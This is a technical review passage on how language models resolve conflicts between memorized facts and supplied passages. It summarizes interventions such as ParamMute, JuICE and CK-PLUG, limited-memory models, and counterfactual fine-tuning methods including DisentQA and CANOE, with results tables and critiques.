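A language model processes text in a stack of layers (Llama 3 8B has 32). It keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position, and each layer adds to those numbers. Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions, for example from a name in the passage to the end of the question. Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time, and researchers often describe them as where a model stores facts. On this account, a feed-forward layer is a large set of neurons, each of which responds to a pattern by shifting the prediction in a fixed direction. A neuron that responds to "capital" and "Australia" together might make "Canberra" more probable. Augenstein's experiments with removing neurons suggest that this account is only roughly accurate.

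To find out what a component does in a knowledge conflict, researchers multiply its output by a number. Zero switches the component off, a number between zero and one weakens it, and a number above one strengthens it. They then check whether the remembered answer or the passage's answer has become more probable.

*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) used this method on models that accept pictures as well as text. Each prompt contained a false statement about a celebrity, building or artwork, followed by a question that identified the subject by either name or picture. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered country 2.2 percent of the time with the name and 83.0 percent with the picture. The gap was much smaller for many other models and questions.

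The researchers switched off the feed-forward layers at the position of the name or picture, five neighboring layers at a time, and measured

M = log P(remembered answer) − log P(passage's answer)

With pictures, M fell, so the models relied more on the passage. With names, M changed much less. The researchers then blocked attention from the name's position to the passage. M rose sharply, but restoring the feed-forward outputs from an ordinary run mostly cancelled the rise. So attention to the false statement normally seems to weaken recall of facts about a named subject. The model needs more layers to recognize a picture, and by then it has already recalled the facts.

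### ParamMute

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, turned this kind of intervention into a method for making models follow their passages. They first looked for feed-forward layers that are unusually active when a model's answer contradicts the passage:

1. They asked Llama 3 8B each question five times without evidence, and kept the question if the same answer came up at least three times.
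2. They had two other models judge whether that answer contradicted a real passage containing the correct answer, and kept only the cases where both judges agreed.
3. For each feed-forward layer, they computed the share of neurons that were active during the answer, and compared the contradicting answers with the agreeing ones.

Most layers hardly differed. The clearest differences were in layers roughly 60 to 85 percent of the way through the model, and the researchers found the same pattern in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They selected the eight layers with the largest gap and changed their output to

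λ × (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …)

where each v is the direction in which a neuron pushes the prediction and each a is how strongly the neuron responds. The researchers set λ to zero, which switches off all eight layers.

Huang and colleagues interpret high activity in these layers as reliance on memory, but their comparison doesn't quite establish this. Both groups are closed-book answers, so the model produced all of them from memory. The groups differ in whether the memory was right, so the selected layers may be more closely tied to false memories than to memory in general. In a further test, switching the layers off made the contradicting answers less probable. The paper reports that the agreeing answers became slightly more probable in one paragraph and slightly less probable in the next.

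After switching off the layers, the researchers trained the model further on about 32,600 questions with passages. One part of the training rewards the correct answer when the passage is present. The other part applies a penalty unless

log P(answer | question, passage) − log P(answer | question) ≥ γ

The margin γ rises from 1 to 5 during training. If the logarithms are natural, the answer must eventually be about 148 times as probable with the passage as without it. A model can meet this condition by getting better at reading the passage or worse at answering without it.

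### What ParamMute gains

The benchmark, CoFaithfulQA, contains about 8,000 questions on which the model's memory is wrong and the passage is right. The table gives averages, in percent, over the benchmark's six question sets.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Passage's answer | Remembered answer | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4 | 10.9 | 14.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on passages | 67.8 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
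| ParamMute's training only | 69.5 | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| Eight layers off, no training | 68.6 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| Full ParamMute | 69.5 | 6.2 | 8.3 |
| Full, but with random feed-forward layers off | 67.7 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Full, but with attention off instead | 68.4 | 6.8 | 9.2 |

ParamMute, which combines training with switching off certain layers, cuts the share of remembered answers from 10.9 to 6.2 percent. Training alone cuts it to 7.0 percent. Switching off the layers as well removes less than one more percentage point and barely affects how often the model gives the passage's answer. Switching off the layers without training does nearly as well as the full method, so the two parts seem to prevent mostly the same errors.

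The choice of layers appears to matter, because switching off random feed-forward layers produced slightly more remembered answers than switching off none. With this many questions, differences of a point are probably not just noise, but they only weakly support the idea that memory enters at these eight layers.

The paper's most impressive result is on ConFiQA, a set of questions with counterfactual contexts. The unmodified model gave the passage's answer only 15.2 percent of the time, and the paper's method raised this by 54.6 points. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it by 51.9 points, so here too, most of the improvement comes from teaching the model how to use a passage.

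Prompts were less effective than training. One prompt presents the passage as something Bob said and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". It lowered the share of remembered answers to 7.9 percent, but the share of answers that matched the passage also fell, from 63.4 to 55.6 percent.

Huang and colleagues examined 50 of ParamMute's remaining errors. In 24 of them the answer partly matched the expected one, and 10 came from mistakes in the benchmark. Of the 16 that were not matters of scoring, three involved an ambiguous passage, two were made up, and 11 were answers from memory, even with the eight layers switched off. Most of these 11 involved dates, counts or specific people and places. When the researchers generated five new answers to each of the 11 questions, the model repeated the same wrong answer all five times in eight cases, so some of the model's firmest memories remain after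 muting.

### The cost of muting

With the eight layers off, the model scored 9.9 percent on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, compared with 64.1 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the method suppresses parametric knowledge. But the problems mainly require arithmetic and reasoning, so the result suggests that turning the layers off also removes abilities the model needs to answer questions. A model can reasonably be said to use only its selection even if it also uses arithmetic and reasoning.

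The damage is reversible. The score recovered to 54.4 percent with λ at 0.5 and to 63.7 percent with the layers fully on. An operator could therefore mute the layers when the passage states the answer and turn them back on for calculations, but a question that requires both using the passage and calculating would be a problem. Switching off ten or more layers also made answers match the passage much less often.

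Muting is reversible, so the facts are still in the weights. Every passage in the benchmark contains the answer, so the results don't show whether a muted model still fills gaps in its evidence from memory. In the *Claudine's Return* example, the passage names the actress but not her role in a television comedy. The model has no answer to copy from the passage, and even a weakened memory might be enough to supply the role.

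### Heads that serve both sources

Other researchers have focused on attention heads. Jin and colleagues proposed in 2024 that some heads promote remembered facts and others promote facts from the context, so removing one group would make the model favor the other source. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that this division does not hold when the form of the conflict changes.

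In one experiment, researchers asked Gemma-2b for the capitals of countries in three conditions: with no conflicting text, after one false sentence, and after a fluent false passage. They then switched off parts of the model one at a time. Removing almost any part made the remembered capital less probable when there was no conflicting text, but more probable after the fluent passage. Only one of the 26 layers had a feed-forward component whose removal made the remembered capital more probable in all three conditions, and only six had attention components whose removal had that effect.

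The effect of removing an individual head could also reverse with the text. The researchers took the four heads whose removal most favored the false capital after a single sentence and tested them with the fluent passage. For two of them, removal now made the false capital less probable. Removing one of these two raised the false capital's probability by 13 percentage points after the single sentence but lowered it by 17 points after the passage, so the label "memory head" might fit the first test but would be wrong for the second.

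Removing more of the useful heads together can also weaken the effect. After the fluent passage, the model gave the remembered capital a probability of 0.03. Removing the best head raised this to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. A head's effect depends on what it receives from earlier layers, so changing an early head can change what a later one does.

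Li and colleagues explain this with a toy model with two layers and one head in each. The model learns to recall facts, such as the capital of China, and to copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same word. They show mathematically that one second-layer head can do both, and that in a simplified setting ordinary training produces such a head. This head copies when the first-layer head gives it information about what came before, and otherwise recalls the fact. When a prompt calls for both, the stronger association determines the output.

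This suggests why removing both heads can fail. After the first head is removed, the second switches from copying to recalling the fact, so removing the second head too destroys the remembered answer that the intervention was meant to bring out.

### Running the model twice

Their method, called JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), avoids this problem. It first tests each head on four examples and keeps a few, such as five, that push toward the desired source in every form of conflict. To answer a question, it runs the model once without changes and saves those heads' outputs. It then runs the model again, adding or subtracting scaled copies of the saved outputs. In the toy model, subtracting them cancels the copying, but the second head can still recall the fact. The drawback is that every answer takes two runs.

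JuICE can push a model toward either its memory or the context it is given. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the chosen source, averaged over six kinds of fact for memory and five tasks for context. In the memory tests, the model had to give the remembered answer despite a fluent false passage in the context.

| Model | Memory, unmodified | Memory, JuICE | Context, unmodified | Context, JuICE |
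|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 0.2 | 73.4 | 45.0 | 66.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2 | 83.0 | 34.9 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.4 | not given here | 43.4 | 66.8 |

The memory columns also matter for an evidence bottleneck. After a fluent false passage, Llama 2 almost never gave the remembered answer, so it would follow the evidence nearly every time in a conflict test. But its memories were intact. Small changes to a few attention heads brought the remembered answer back in 83.0 percent of cases, about as often as the model gave it with no conflicting text (82.5 percent).

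JuICE had more modest results in the other direction. On passages with swapped names, it raised the share of answers that matched the passage from 18.5 to 35.3 percent for Llama 3 8B, and from 24.5 to 49.5 percent for Llama 2 7B. The starting rates are low because these are base models without instruction training.

### Whether "memory heads" and "context heads" exist

Fouilhé and colleagues, who compared 31 models in a September 2026 study, cite the finding about heads changing roles but did not test individual heads. Their results are indirectly relevant because they show how easily a change in the prompt's wording can alter how often a model answers from memory. After a false sentence about a capital, Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital 0.0 percent of the time when the prompt had a question-and-answer format, but 95.0 percent of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the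 capital of" and the country's name. A head identified as important with the first wording might do something quite different with the second.

They also measured which of the two answers each model favored at each layer. A clear preference appeared only in the second half of the network. This is compatible with ParamMute's choice of later layers, though a preference may arise before it can be detected. In the picture experiments, earlier feed-forward layers supplied the facts.

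Attention heads don't divide strictly into memory heads and context heads. A looser division may exist, since JuICE depends on finding heads that push the output in a consistent direction across several kinds of conflict. But an operator who switches off a few heads after testing one kind of prompt can't assume that this will reduce the use of memory on another.

### Adjusting the output probabilities

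Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, present a method called CK-PLUG that works on the model's next-token probabilities instead of its components. It first looks for signs of conflict by measuring how a passage changes the model's certainty:

confidence gain = entropy without the passage − entropy with the passage

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and it is zero when one answer has all the probability. Suppose that without a passage, a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 90 percent and "Sydney" 10 percent, for an entropy of 0.47 bits. If a passage naming Sydney changes the probabilities to 50 percent each, the entropy rises to 1 bit. The confidence gain is the entropy without the passage minus the entropy with it, which here is −0.53, and a negative value indicates a conflict. If the passage instead names Canberra and raises its probability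 to 99 percent, the gain is about +0.39.

CK-PLUG adjusts the probabilities only where the gain is negative. A single parameter sets how far it shifts them toward memory or the passage. With counterfactual passages, Llama 3 8B's memory recall, the rate at which it gives remembered answers, was 42.1 percent without the method. With the method, memory recall ranged from 9.9 to 71.9 percent, depending on the parameter.

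This is a wide range for a method with one setting, but even its lowest figure is almost one answer in ten. The detection step also misses some uses of memory, which matters to anyone who wants answers based only on the selection. When a passage agrees with memory, the model usually becomes more certain, so the gain is positive and CK-PLUG changes nothing. The same could happen with a passage that places Australia's capital between Sydney and Melbourne. If this makes the model more confident of "Canberra", CK-PLUG will leave that answer alone, even though the passage doesn't contain it.

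### Keeping facts out of the weights

A more radical approach is to train a model that looks facts up instead of storing them. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) did this with models of up to 382 million parameters in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. Later work calls these models limited memory language models.

Zhao and colleagues want a model's weights to hold general knowledge, such as that people are born at some time and place, but not specific facts, such as that Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769, in Ajaccio. An annotating model therefore goes through the training text and inserts a lookup before each specific fact, such as "Napoleon, birthplace", followed by the value "Ajaccio". The model being trained learns to write the lookup and to continue the text after the value, but it is not trained to predict the value itself, so training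 does little to make it memorize the value. When the finished model writes a lookup, a program finds the closest match in a database of 54.6 million facts and inserts the value into the text.

This division keeps language and common sense in the weights and particular facts outside them, which is close to what a sensible reading of "only from the selection" requires. The table compares results on two tests: the share of statements in generated biographies that a trusted source supports, and the percentage of missing facts that a model filled in correctly.

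| Model | Biographies | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 382 million parameters | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| Limited-memory, 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 34.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-2, 355 million, with retrieved articles | 20.1 | 75.8 |
| Limited-memory GPT-2, 355 million | 23.9 | 58.7 |

The lookups let a small model come close to one about 18 times its size without hurting its general language ability. But ordinary retrieval did much better on the missing facts. Zhao and colleagues say retrieval also suits long or unstructured evidence better, which is what most question-answering pipelines have to handle.

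Deleting a fact from the database should make the model unable to state it. On TOFU, a test of how well models forget selected information, deletion met the standard for successful forgetting without reducing the model's general ability. The standard is a p-value above 0.05, meaning that the test detected no significant difference from a model that had never learned the information. This result doesn't prove that the model retains none of the deleted information.

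The language model can still memorize facts that the annotating model fails to mark. If the annotating model marks "Ajaccio" in one sentence but not in another, training on the second sentence rewards the language model for remembering the town. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the original method left many facts unmarked. Its newer method extracted about 240 million items from a Wikipedia corpus, compared with about 145 million for the original method on the same text.

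The newer method marks short pieces of text instead of facts in a fixed format, which lets it cover general web pages as well as Wikipedia. The model now emits a special marker instead of writing a query in words, and a program uses the model's internal state at that point to search for the best match. A reader can still see the returned value and trace it to a source document, but can't read the query.

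The 360-million-parameter model predicted text better than an ordinary model of the same size trained on 40 times as much data. On a set of short factual questions, it roughly matched GPT-4o mini and beat Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results reflect the database more than the small model's own abilities, and the larger models presumably had to answer from memory.

The main drawback is that an operator can't apply the method to an existing model. Someone has to annotate the whole training corpus, train a new model on it, and maintain a database that grew to 2.2 billion items in the largest experiment. The models are also tiny by current standards, so it is unclear whether a model large enough to reason well over difficult passages could be kept equally free of facts.

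### Replacing names with placeholders

A much cheaper option is to leave the weights alone and remove the names that prompt the model to recall facts. A program replaces every name in the question and the selection with a placeholder, using the same placeholder for the same thing throughout, and restores the names in the answer. The formula for the evidence bottleneck becomes

A = f(m(Q), m(S); w)

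where m is the replacement step. The question about Australia turns into "What is the capital of Country 1?", and the selection into "The capital of Country 1 lies between City 1 and City 2." The weights still hold the fact about Canberra, but nothing in the input points to it. The same step would help with *Claudine's Return*, because a model that sees only "Actress 1" can't recall which role she played elsewhere.

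Other details can still reveal what a passage is about after its names are replaced. A mention of kangaroos and a federal parliament identifies Country 1 as Australia, and a date or a quotation can identify an event. A program that also hides those details may remove what the question is about. The program also has to catch shortened forms of a name, which the one that made altered passages for Ju and colleagues sometimes missed.

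Tests with fictional names give some idea of how placeholders would affect accuracy. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score dropped when Yun and colleagues replaced the facts in their questions. Placeholders could lower accuracy more than invented names do, because "City 1" provides less context for interpreting a sentence than a plausible name. They could also lower it less, because they don't resemble anything in the model's memory.

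## Training on altered passages: substitution data and DisentQA

Another way to reduce a model's use of memory is to train it on passages that contradict what it remembers. Several groups tried this in 2021 and 2022, but their models are now obsolete, so we can infer little from their results about how current systems behave. Their training sets are still worth studying because the kind of passage they contain determines which uses of memory the training discourages.

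### One question with two passages

In *DisentQA*, Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) give a typical training pair for the question of which country borders both Belarus and Romania. One passage lists Ukraine's seven neighbors, including those two, and its label (the answer that training rewards) is "Ukraine". The other passage is identical except that "Brazil" replaces "Ukraine", and its label is "Brazil".

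Training usually works by lowering a penalty:

penalty = −log₂ P(label)

Suppose a model ignores the passage and gives "Ukraine" a probability of 99 percent from memory. With the true passage, the penalty is about 0.01 bits, so training barely changes the model. With the altered passage, "Brazil" gets at most 1 percent, and the penalty is at least 6.6 bits. A model that never uses the passage gives the same probabilities in both cases, so its lowest possible average penalty is 1 bit, which it reaches by giving each country 50 percent. A model that uses the passage can bring the penalty close to zero in both cases.

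Ordinary training data do less to teach a model to use the passage. When the passage contains the true answer, the model can predict the label from either the passage or memory. When the passage lacks it, the model often has only memory to use. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites work by Goyal and colleagues in which training a model on many answers it already knew made it rely more on memory.

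The model has to read the altered passage to answer correctly, but this doesn't remove memory from the computation. The toy answerer described earlier gives 5 points to a name the passage states and 3 to a name it remembers, so it correctly answers "Ukraine" with the true passage and "Brazil" with the altered one. Training could lower its penalty further by raising the 5 points to 10 and leaving the 3 unchanged. If the passage were then empty, the answerer would still say "Ukraine" from memory.

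A model could also learn to treat the two passages differently. Brazil obviously doesn't border Poland, so the model might copy the answer from a passage that looks wrong and use its memory otherwise. It would get both labels right and pass any test that altered passages in the same way.

### The remedy of 2021

Longpre and colleagues, who introduced the test with swapped names, also trained models on swapped names. They started from Natural Questions, with one retrieved passage per question, and added an altered copy of every passage that contained an answer their program could replace. These copies enlarged the training set by 25 percent.

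The table gives memorization ratios on altered passages and accuracy on unaltered ones, in percent, before and after the change to the training data.

| Test questions | Ratio before | Ratio after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 29.5 | 2.6 | 70.9 | 64.9 |
| New, with answers seen in training | 27.1 | 1.9 | 62.7 | 64.2 |
| New, with unseen answers | 1.5 | 0.0 | 32.9 | 40.0 |
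| NewsQA | 9.3 | 0.6 | 21.4 | 25.8 |

The ratio fell almost to zero even on NewsQA, whose questions were not in the training data. Accuracy also rose by 7.1 and 4.4 points on the two less familiar sets. Longpre and colleagues attribute this gain to the model's greater reliance on the passage, since memory can suggest a wrong answer to an unfamiliar question. On the training questions, accuracy fell by 6.0 points (the paper reports 5.0, which doesn't match its own figures). The model had probably been answering some of those questions from memory, which helps only when the test repeats the training set.

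The low ratios are limited as evidence because, as before, they leave out answers that match neither name. Also, the same program altered both the training and test passages, so the model may have learned to handle that program's alterations rather than contradictions in general.

The training set also kept its original examples, including those with retrieved passages that lacked the answer (about half of the retrieved passages, in the similar setup that Chen and colleagues tested). Their label was still the true answer, so the training may have discouraged override while still rewarding the model for adding answers that weren't in the passage. A conflict test can't detect whether the model learned to add answers this way.

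### A model that gives two answers

Aharoni and colleagues trained T5 models to write two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. A user could then see whether the two sources disagreed. The training data contained four kinds of passage:

| Passage | Training examples | Passage answer | Memory answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 85,540 | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Altered | 30,653 | Brazil | Ukraine |
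| Empty | 85,540 | unanswerable | Ukraine |
| Random | 85,540 | unanswerable | Ukraine |

The true passages came from Natural Questions, whose human annotators had marked them as containing the answer. There are fewer altered passages because the swapping program works only when the answer is a named entity. In the Ukraine example, the random passage describes a Hindu epic.

The researchers trained separate models on different mixes of passages to find out what each kind contributed. Some models gave both answers, and others gave only the passage answer. The test used 1,365 questions, each with all four kinds of passage. The table shows the percentage of passage answers that the 11-billion-parameter version of T5 got right. For random passages, the right answer is "unanswerable".

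| Training passages | Answers given | True | Altered | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True only | one | 79.3 | 66.8 | – |
| True, altered | one | 80.7 | 79.6 | – |
| True, empty, random | one | 80.8 | 69.3 | 27.7 |
| All four | one | 78.3 | 85.0 | 99.3 |
| True, altered | two | 80.4 | 76.9 | – |
| True, empty, random | two | 80.2 | 64.6 | 35.6 |
| All four | two | 78.1 | 84.9 | 99.5 |

Adding altered passages to the training data raised the one-answer models' accuracy on altered test passages by about 13 points, and adding empty and random passages raised it by another 5. Asking for a second answer made little difference when the training data included all four kinds of passage (original, altered, empty and random).

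Oddly, the fully trained models did better on altered passages than on true ones. Aharoni and colleagues suspect that the models could tell the altered text was somewhat unnatural. If so, the models could have learned to copy only from passages that seemed strange, though the scores don't show that they did. Strict scoring may also have lowered the results on true passages, since it counted "Napoleon" as wrong when the expected answer was "Napoleon Bonaparte".

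Training on random passages helped surprisingly little without altered ones. The two-answer model trained on true, empty and random passages recognized that every empty passage lacked an answer, but did so for only 35.6 percent of the random ones, even though its training data included 85,540 random passages. In the other 879 cases, it gave the same name as both its passage answer and its memory answer. It took 176 of these names from the irrelevant passage, and many of the rest seem to have come from memory. For example, when asked who won the 2018 women's Royal Rumble, a wrestling match, it twice answered "Naomi", a wrestler who took part but didn't win.

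A smaller T5 with 770 million parameters recognized 63.8 percent of the random passages after the same training. The larger model may have done worse because it could answer more questions from memory, but the researchers did not test this. When the training included altered passages, both models recognized nearly all the random ones. Perhaps the altered passages taught them to check what a passage contained, which they also had to do to recognize that a random one was irrelevant.

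### Why altered passages do not teach a model to decline

Every altered passage still contains an answer to its question, so a model that always answers can get every altered example right without learning to report when a passage lacks one. These examples train against override, but training against silent supplementation requires passages that are empty, random or otherwise insufficient.

On altered passages, the two-answer model trained only on true and altered passages gave the passage's answer 76.9 percent of the time, compared with 66.8 percent for the one-answer model trained only on true passages. But when the passage was empty, the two-answer model's passage answer and memory answer matched in all but one of 1,365 cases (99.93 percent). The model was therefore presenting guesses and remembered answers as if they came from a passage. About a fifth of them were correct. With random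 passages, the two answers matched in 99.71 percent of cases.

This comparison is somewhat unfair because the model's training included no empty passages and no "unanswerable" label, so it had no examples of declining to answer. But a model trained only on altered passages also lacks those examples.

Training on all four kinds of passage fixed this failure for empty and random passages. These are the easiest cases because nothing in the passage relates to the question, as when a question about the borders of Belarus is paired with a passage about a Hindu epic. A harder case would be a passage that places Australia's capital between Sydney and Melbourne without naming it. Aharoni and colleagues describe their random passages as a proof of concept and recommend using more distracting ones.

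Joren and colleagues later trained models on data in which they had replaced some answers with "I don't know." In one version, they replaced answers only when the context was insufficient. The trained models often gave more correct answers, but they still made up answers more often than they declined to answer. This kind of training needs insufficient passages, but including them doesn't ensure that it works.

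A model can also learn to decline too often. Aharoni and colleagues examined 73 questions with true passages that the model trained only on true passages got right but the two-answer model trained on all four kinds got wrong. In 8 cases, it answered "unanswerable" although the passage contained the answer. In another 12, it gave a wrong answer that didn't appear in the passage, so it may still have been using its memory.

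### The memory answer depends on the passage

Changing the passage could change the memory answer, which would not happen if that answer came only from the question and the weights. For the test question "Who is the guy on Keeping Up with the Kardashians?", the model received a passage about Jonathan Cheban, who appeared on the show, and gave "Scott Disick" as its memory answer. When the researchers replaced Cheban's name in the passage with Jason Momoa's, the memory answer became "Kanye West".

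The same thing happened across the whole test. The model trained on all four kinds gave a correct memory answer for 74.9 percent of questions with a true passage, 44.7 percent with an altered one, 31.1 percent with none and 30.2 percent with a random one. The score was highest for true passages because the two answers were always the same in those training examples, so the model could learn to repeat the passage answer.

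The memory answer was right more often when the model was given an altered passage, which no longer contained the right name, than when it was given no passage. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the model used hints from the rest of the text. For example, a list of Ukraine's neighbors still points to Ukraine after "Brazil" replaces the name. If so, some of these "memory" answers combined a remembered fact with clues from the passage.

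In 18.5 percent of the altered cases, the model gave the same answer for both the passage and its memory. Sometimes it took both answers from the passage. When the researchers replaced "Sigmund Freud" with "Robert Remak" in a passage about the founding of psychoanalysis, the model named Remak in both answers. In other cases, both answers came from memory. The model answered "Johnny Depp" both times when asked who starred in *Pirates of the Caribbean*, although the researchers had changed his name to "Ben Savage" in the table of film roles it was given.

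The memory answers also came largely from the fine-tuning data. With an empty passage, the model got 31.1 percent right overall but only 7.4 percent on questions whose answers had not appeared in that data. The memory answers were therefore a poor guide to what the model had learned from web text.

A disagreement between the two answers can still alert a user to a conflict, but the labels don't establish where either answer came from. Wallat and colleagues propose citing "model memory" for remembered statements. That label wouldn't establish where a statement came from either, even if developers trained a model specifically to apply it.

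### Training a model to disclose its use of memory

Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, developed a similar method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning, at about the same time. They also wanted a model to follow a passage that answers the question. If the passage doesn't answer it, however, their model should use its memory. With S for the passage and Q for the question, the training target is

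- the passage's answer, if S logically implies an answer to Q
- the original model's closed-book answer to Q, if S doesn't

The model also adds a note, such as "from context" or "irrelevant context". If a model's closed-book answer to the question about Australia's capital is "Canberra", the three training methods would use the following labels. The DisentQA column gives only the label for the passage answer.

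| Passage | Longpre and colleagues | DisentQA | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra (from context) |
| Sydney is the capital | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney (from context) |
| Off-topic | Canberra | unanswerable | Canberra (irrelevant context) |
| The capital is between Sydney and Melbourne | Canberra | no such examples | Canberra (irrelevant context) |

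In the bottom two rows, Li and colleagues' method trains the model to supply the missing answer from memory and add a note that it did so. The note helps only if it is reliable and the interface displays it.

The closed-book answer is used as the label even when it is wrong. If the label were always the true answer, the model would have to learn facts that neither its passage nor its memory contained, and Li and colleagues found that such examples teach a model to ignore its passages. With closed-book labels, though, the model never learns to combine its passage with its memory. When each holds half of the answer, as with *Claudine's Return*, the label is whatever wrong answer the model gave without the passage.

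Some of the passages without an answer are harder than DisentQA's. They come from SQuAD 2.0, a question set in which people marked passages that are on topic but don't answer the question. For example, one question is how British art has survived in Normandy, but the passage describes how Norman art survived in Britain. Models without this training copied "stonework or metalwork" from the passage. The trained model answered "In museums (irrelevant context)". This guess counted as a success because the test only checked that the answer had not come from the passage.

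The researchers created altered passages by having a T5 model write plausible false answers to replace the correct ones. For a question about where Warsaw Pact officials met to dissolve the alliance, it replaced "Hungary" with "Russia". The altered test set used only questions that all five original models had answered correctly without a passage, so its passages contradicted answers the models could give from memory.

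The largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, scored 24 times as high on these passages after knowledge-aware fine-tuning as after ordinary fine-tuning with true answers as labels. The ratio is so large because the ordinary version scored very low, at most about 4 percent, since no score can exceed 100 percent. On passages without an answer, knowledge-aware fine-tuning raised the score sixfold.

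In further experiments with T5, Li and colleagues reduced the share of each kind of training passage separately. Training on fewer altered passages made the model follow contradicting passages less often, and training on fewer irrelevant ones made it take answers from irrelevant passages more often. Each change had relatively little effect on the other problem, which is further evidence that the two kinds of passage train different behavior.

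Better labels also helped without altered passages. When every label was the true answer, whether or not the passage supported it, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored 15 percent on contradicting passages. The score rose to 33 percent when the researchers used strict filters to find unsupportive passages and labeled them with closed-book answers. It reached 52 percent when they also left out TriviaQA, whose retrieved passages often contain the answer without supporting it.

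Models trained on false passages mostly learned to follow the passage without memorizing its claims. Li and colleagues tested this by asking the trained models the same questions without passages. The largest PaLM gave the false answer from its training data 0.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent before training. The increase was at most 1.1 points for any of the five models.

Later tests were less favorable. In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that an adapted version of this training made newer models almost perfect on simple artificial conflicts but brought no comparable gain on more realistic data. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that fine-tuning taught a model to use its context but not when to ignore it.

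### Training a model to lose confidence

In *PINTO*, Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained an answering model to be less confident when the text it was supposed to rely on was missing or damaged. Their pipeline answers multiple-choice questions without documents. A model with 20 billion parameters writes a short rationale for each option. A T5 model with 220 million parameters then reads the question, the options and each rationale, and scores the options. The rationales serve as the selection, although their content comes from the larger model's memory.

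During training, the answering model sees each question with its intact rationales and again with damaged ones. The program either hides the rationales completely or replaces 30 percent of their tokens with random ones. For the damaged version, it also softens the target:

new target = (1 − ε) × original target + ε × equal probabilities

ε is a number between 0 and 1. With five options and ε at 0.5, the target for the correct option falls from 100 to 60 percent, and the target for each other option rises from 0 to 10 percent.

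On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, this training raised accuracy to 61.7 percent, from 59.5 percent for the same pipeline without damaged rationales. A measure of how well the rationales helped another model predict the answerer's choices rose from 18.8 to 24.2. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the answers reflected the rationales more faithfully.

In a more direct test, they also had the larger model write rationales for a different question but with the original options. If the answers depended mainly on the rationales, accuracy should have fallen sharply. It fell by only 2.62 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.55 on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. These drops were larger than for the pipeline without damaged rationales (0.88 and 0.35), which the researchers count as greater faithfulness. But with the wrong rationales, the model did about as well as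 a T5 trained without rationales, which scored 58.7 percent on CommonsenseQA.

The wrong rationales still discussed the right options, so some of them may have helped. But the small drops are probably due more to the training target. Because ε is always less than 1, the correct option keeps the highest target even when the rationale is fully hidden, so training still rewards the model for finding the right answer without the rationale, as long as it is less confident. Accuracy depends only on which option the model ranks first, so it can't show whether the model's confidence fell.

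## Counterfactual training since 2025: synthetic tasks, reinforcement learning and larger datasets

More recent work trains newer models on altered passages, often through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models this way in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, using short questions whose answers a program can score. They call their method CANOE.

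### Questions made from a database

CANOE's training questions are built from Wikidata, which stores facts as triples, such as "Super Mario, country of origin, Japan". The researchers collected 30,762 triples. GPT-4o wrote a passage and a question for each triple it was given, with the last item in the triple as the answer. A program could then check answers by comparing text, so no person had to label the data.

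The 10,000 training examples are of four types:

| Type | Examples | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 2,000 | a passage that states the answer |
| Reasoning-required | 2,000 | a passage with a chain of two to four facts |
| Inconsistent | 1,000 | passages for up to three questions, in random order |
| Counterfactual | 5,000 | any of the above, written around a false answer |

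For a counterfactual example, GPT-4o first names a real entity similar to the true answer, such as South Korea in place of Japan, and then writes a new passage based on the false triple. This passage should contain fewer clues to the true answer than one in which a program has only swapped a name. The label "inconsistent" is slightly misleading, because the extra passages belong to other questions and mostly act as distractors. All four types include the answer to the question, so the training data has no examples with insufficient evidence.

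### Three rewards

The prompt tells the model to write out its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. Each output can earn three points:

- one if the short answer matches the expected answer
- one if the long answer, put in place of the passage, leads the same model to the expected short answer
- one if the output has the required format

For each question, the model writes seven outputs, and training compares them with one another:

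advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a passage gives South Korea as Super Mario's country of origin. Of seven outputs, six give "Japan" and earn only the format point, while one gives "South Korea" and earns all three points. The average is 1.29 and the standard deviation 0.70, so the advantage is about 2.4 for "South Korea" and −0.4 for each of the others. Training then makes "South Korea" more probable and "Japan" less probable.

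If all seven outputs are "Japan", they receive the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the conflict. Supervised training on the same example would make its largest update in this case, because its loss is highest when the model gives the label a low probability. Reinforcement learning works only if the model follows the passage at least occasionally. This was a small obstacle here, since even before training, the Llama model gave the passage's answer to more than half of the questions in ConFiQA, a set with counterfactual passages.

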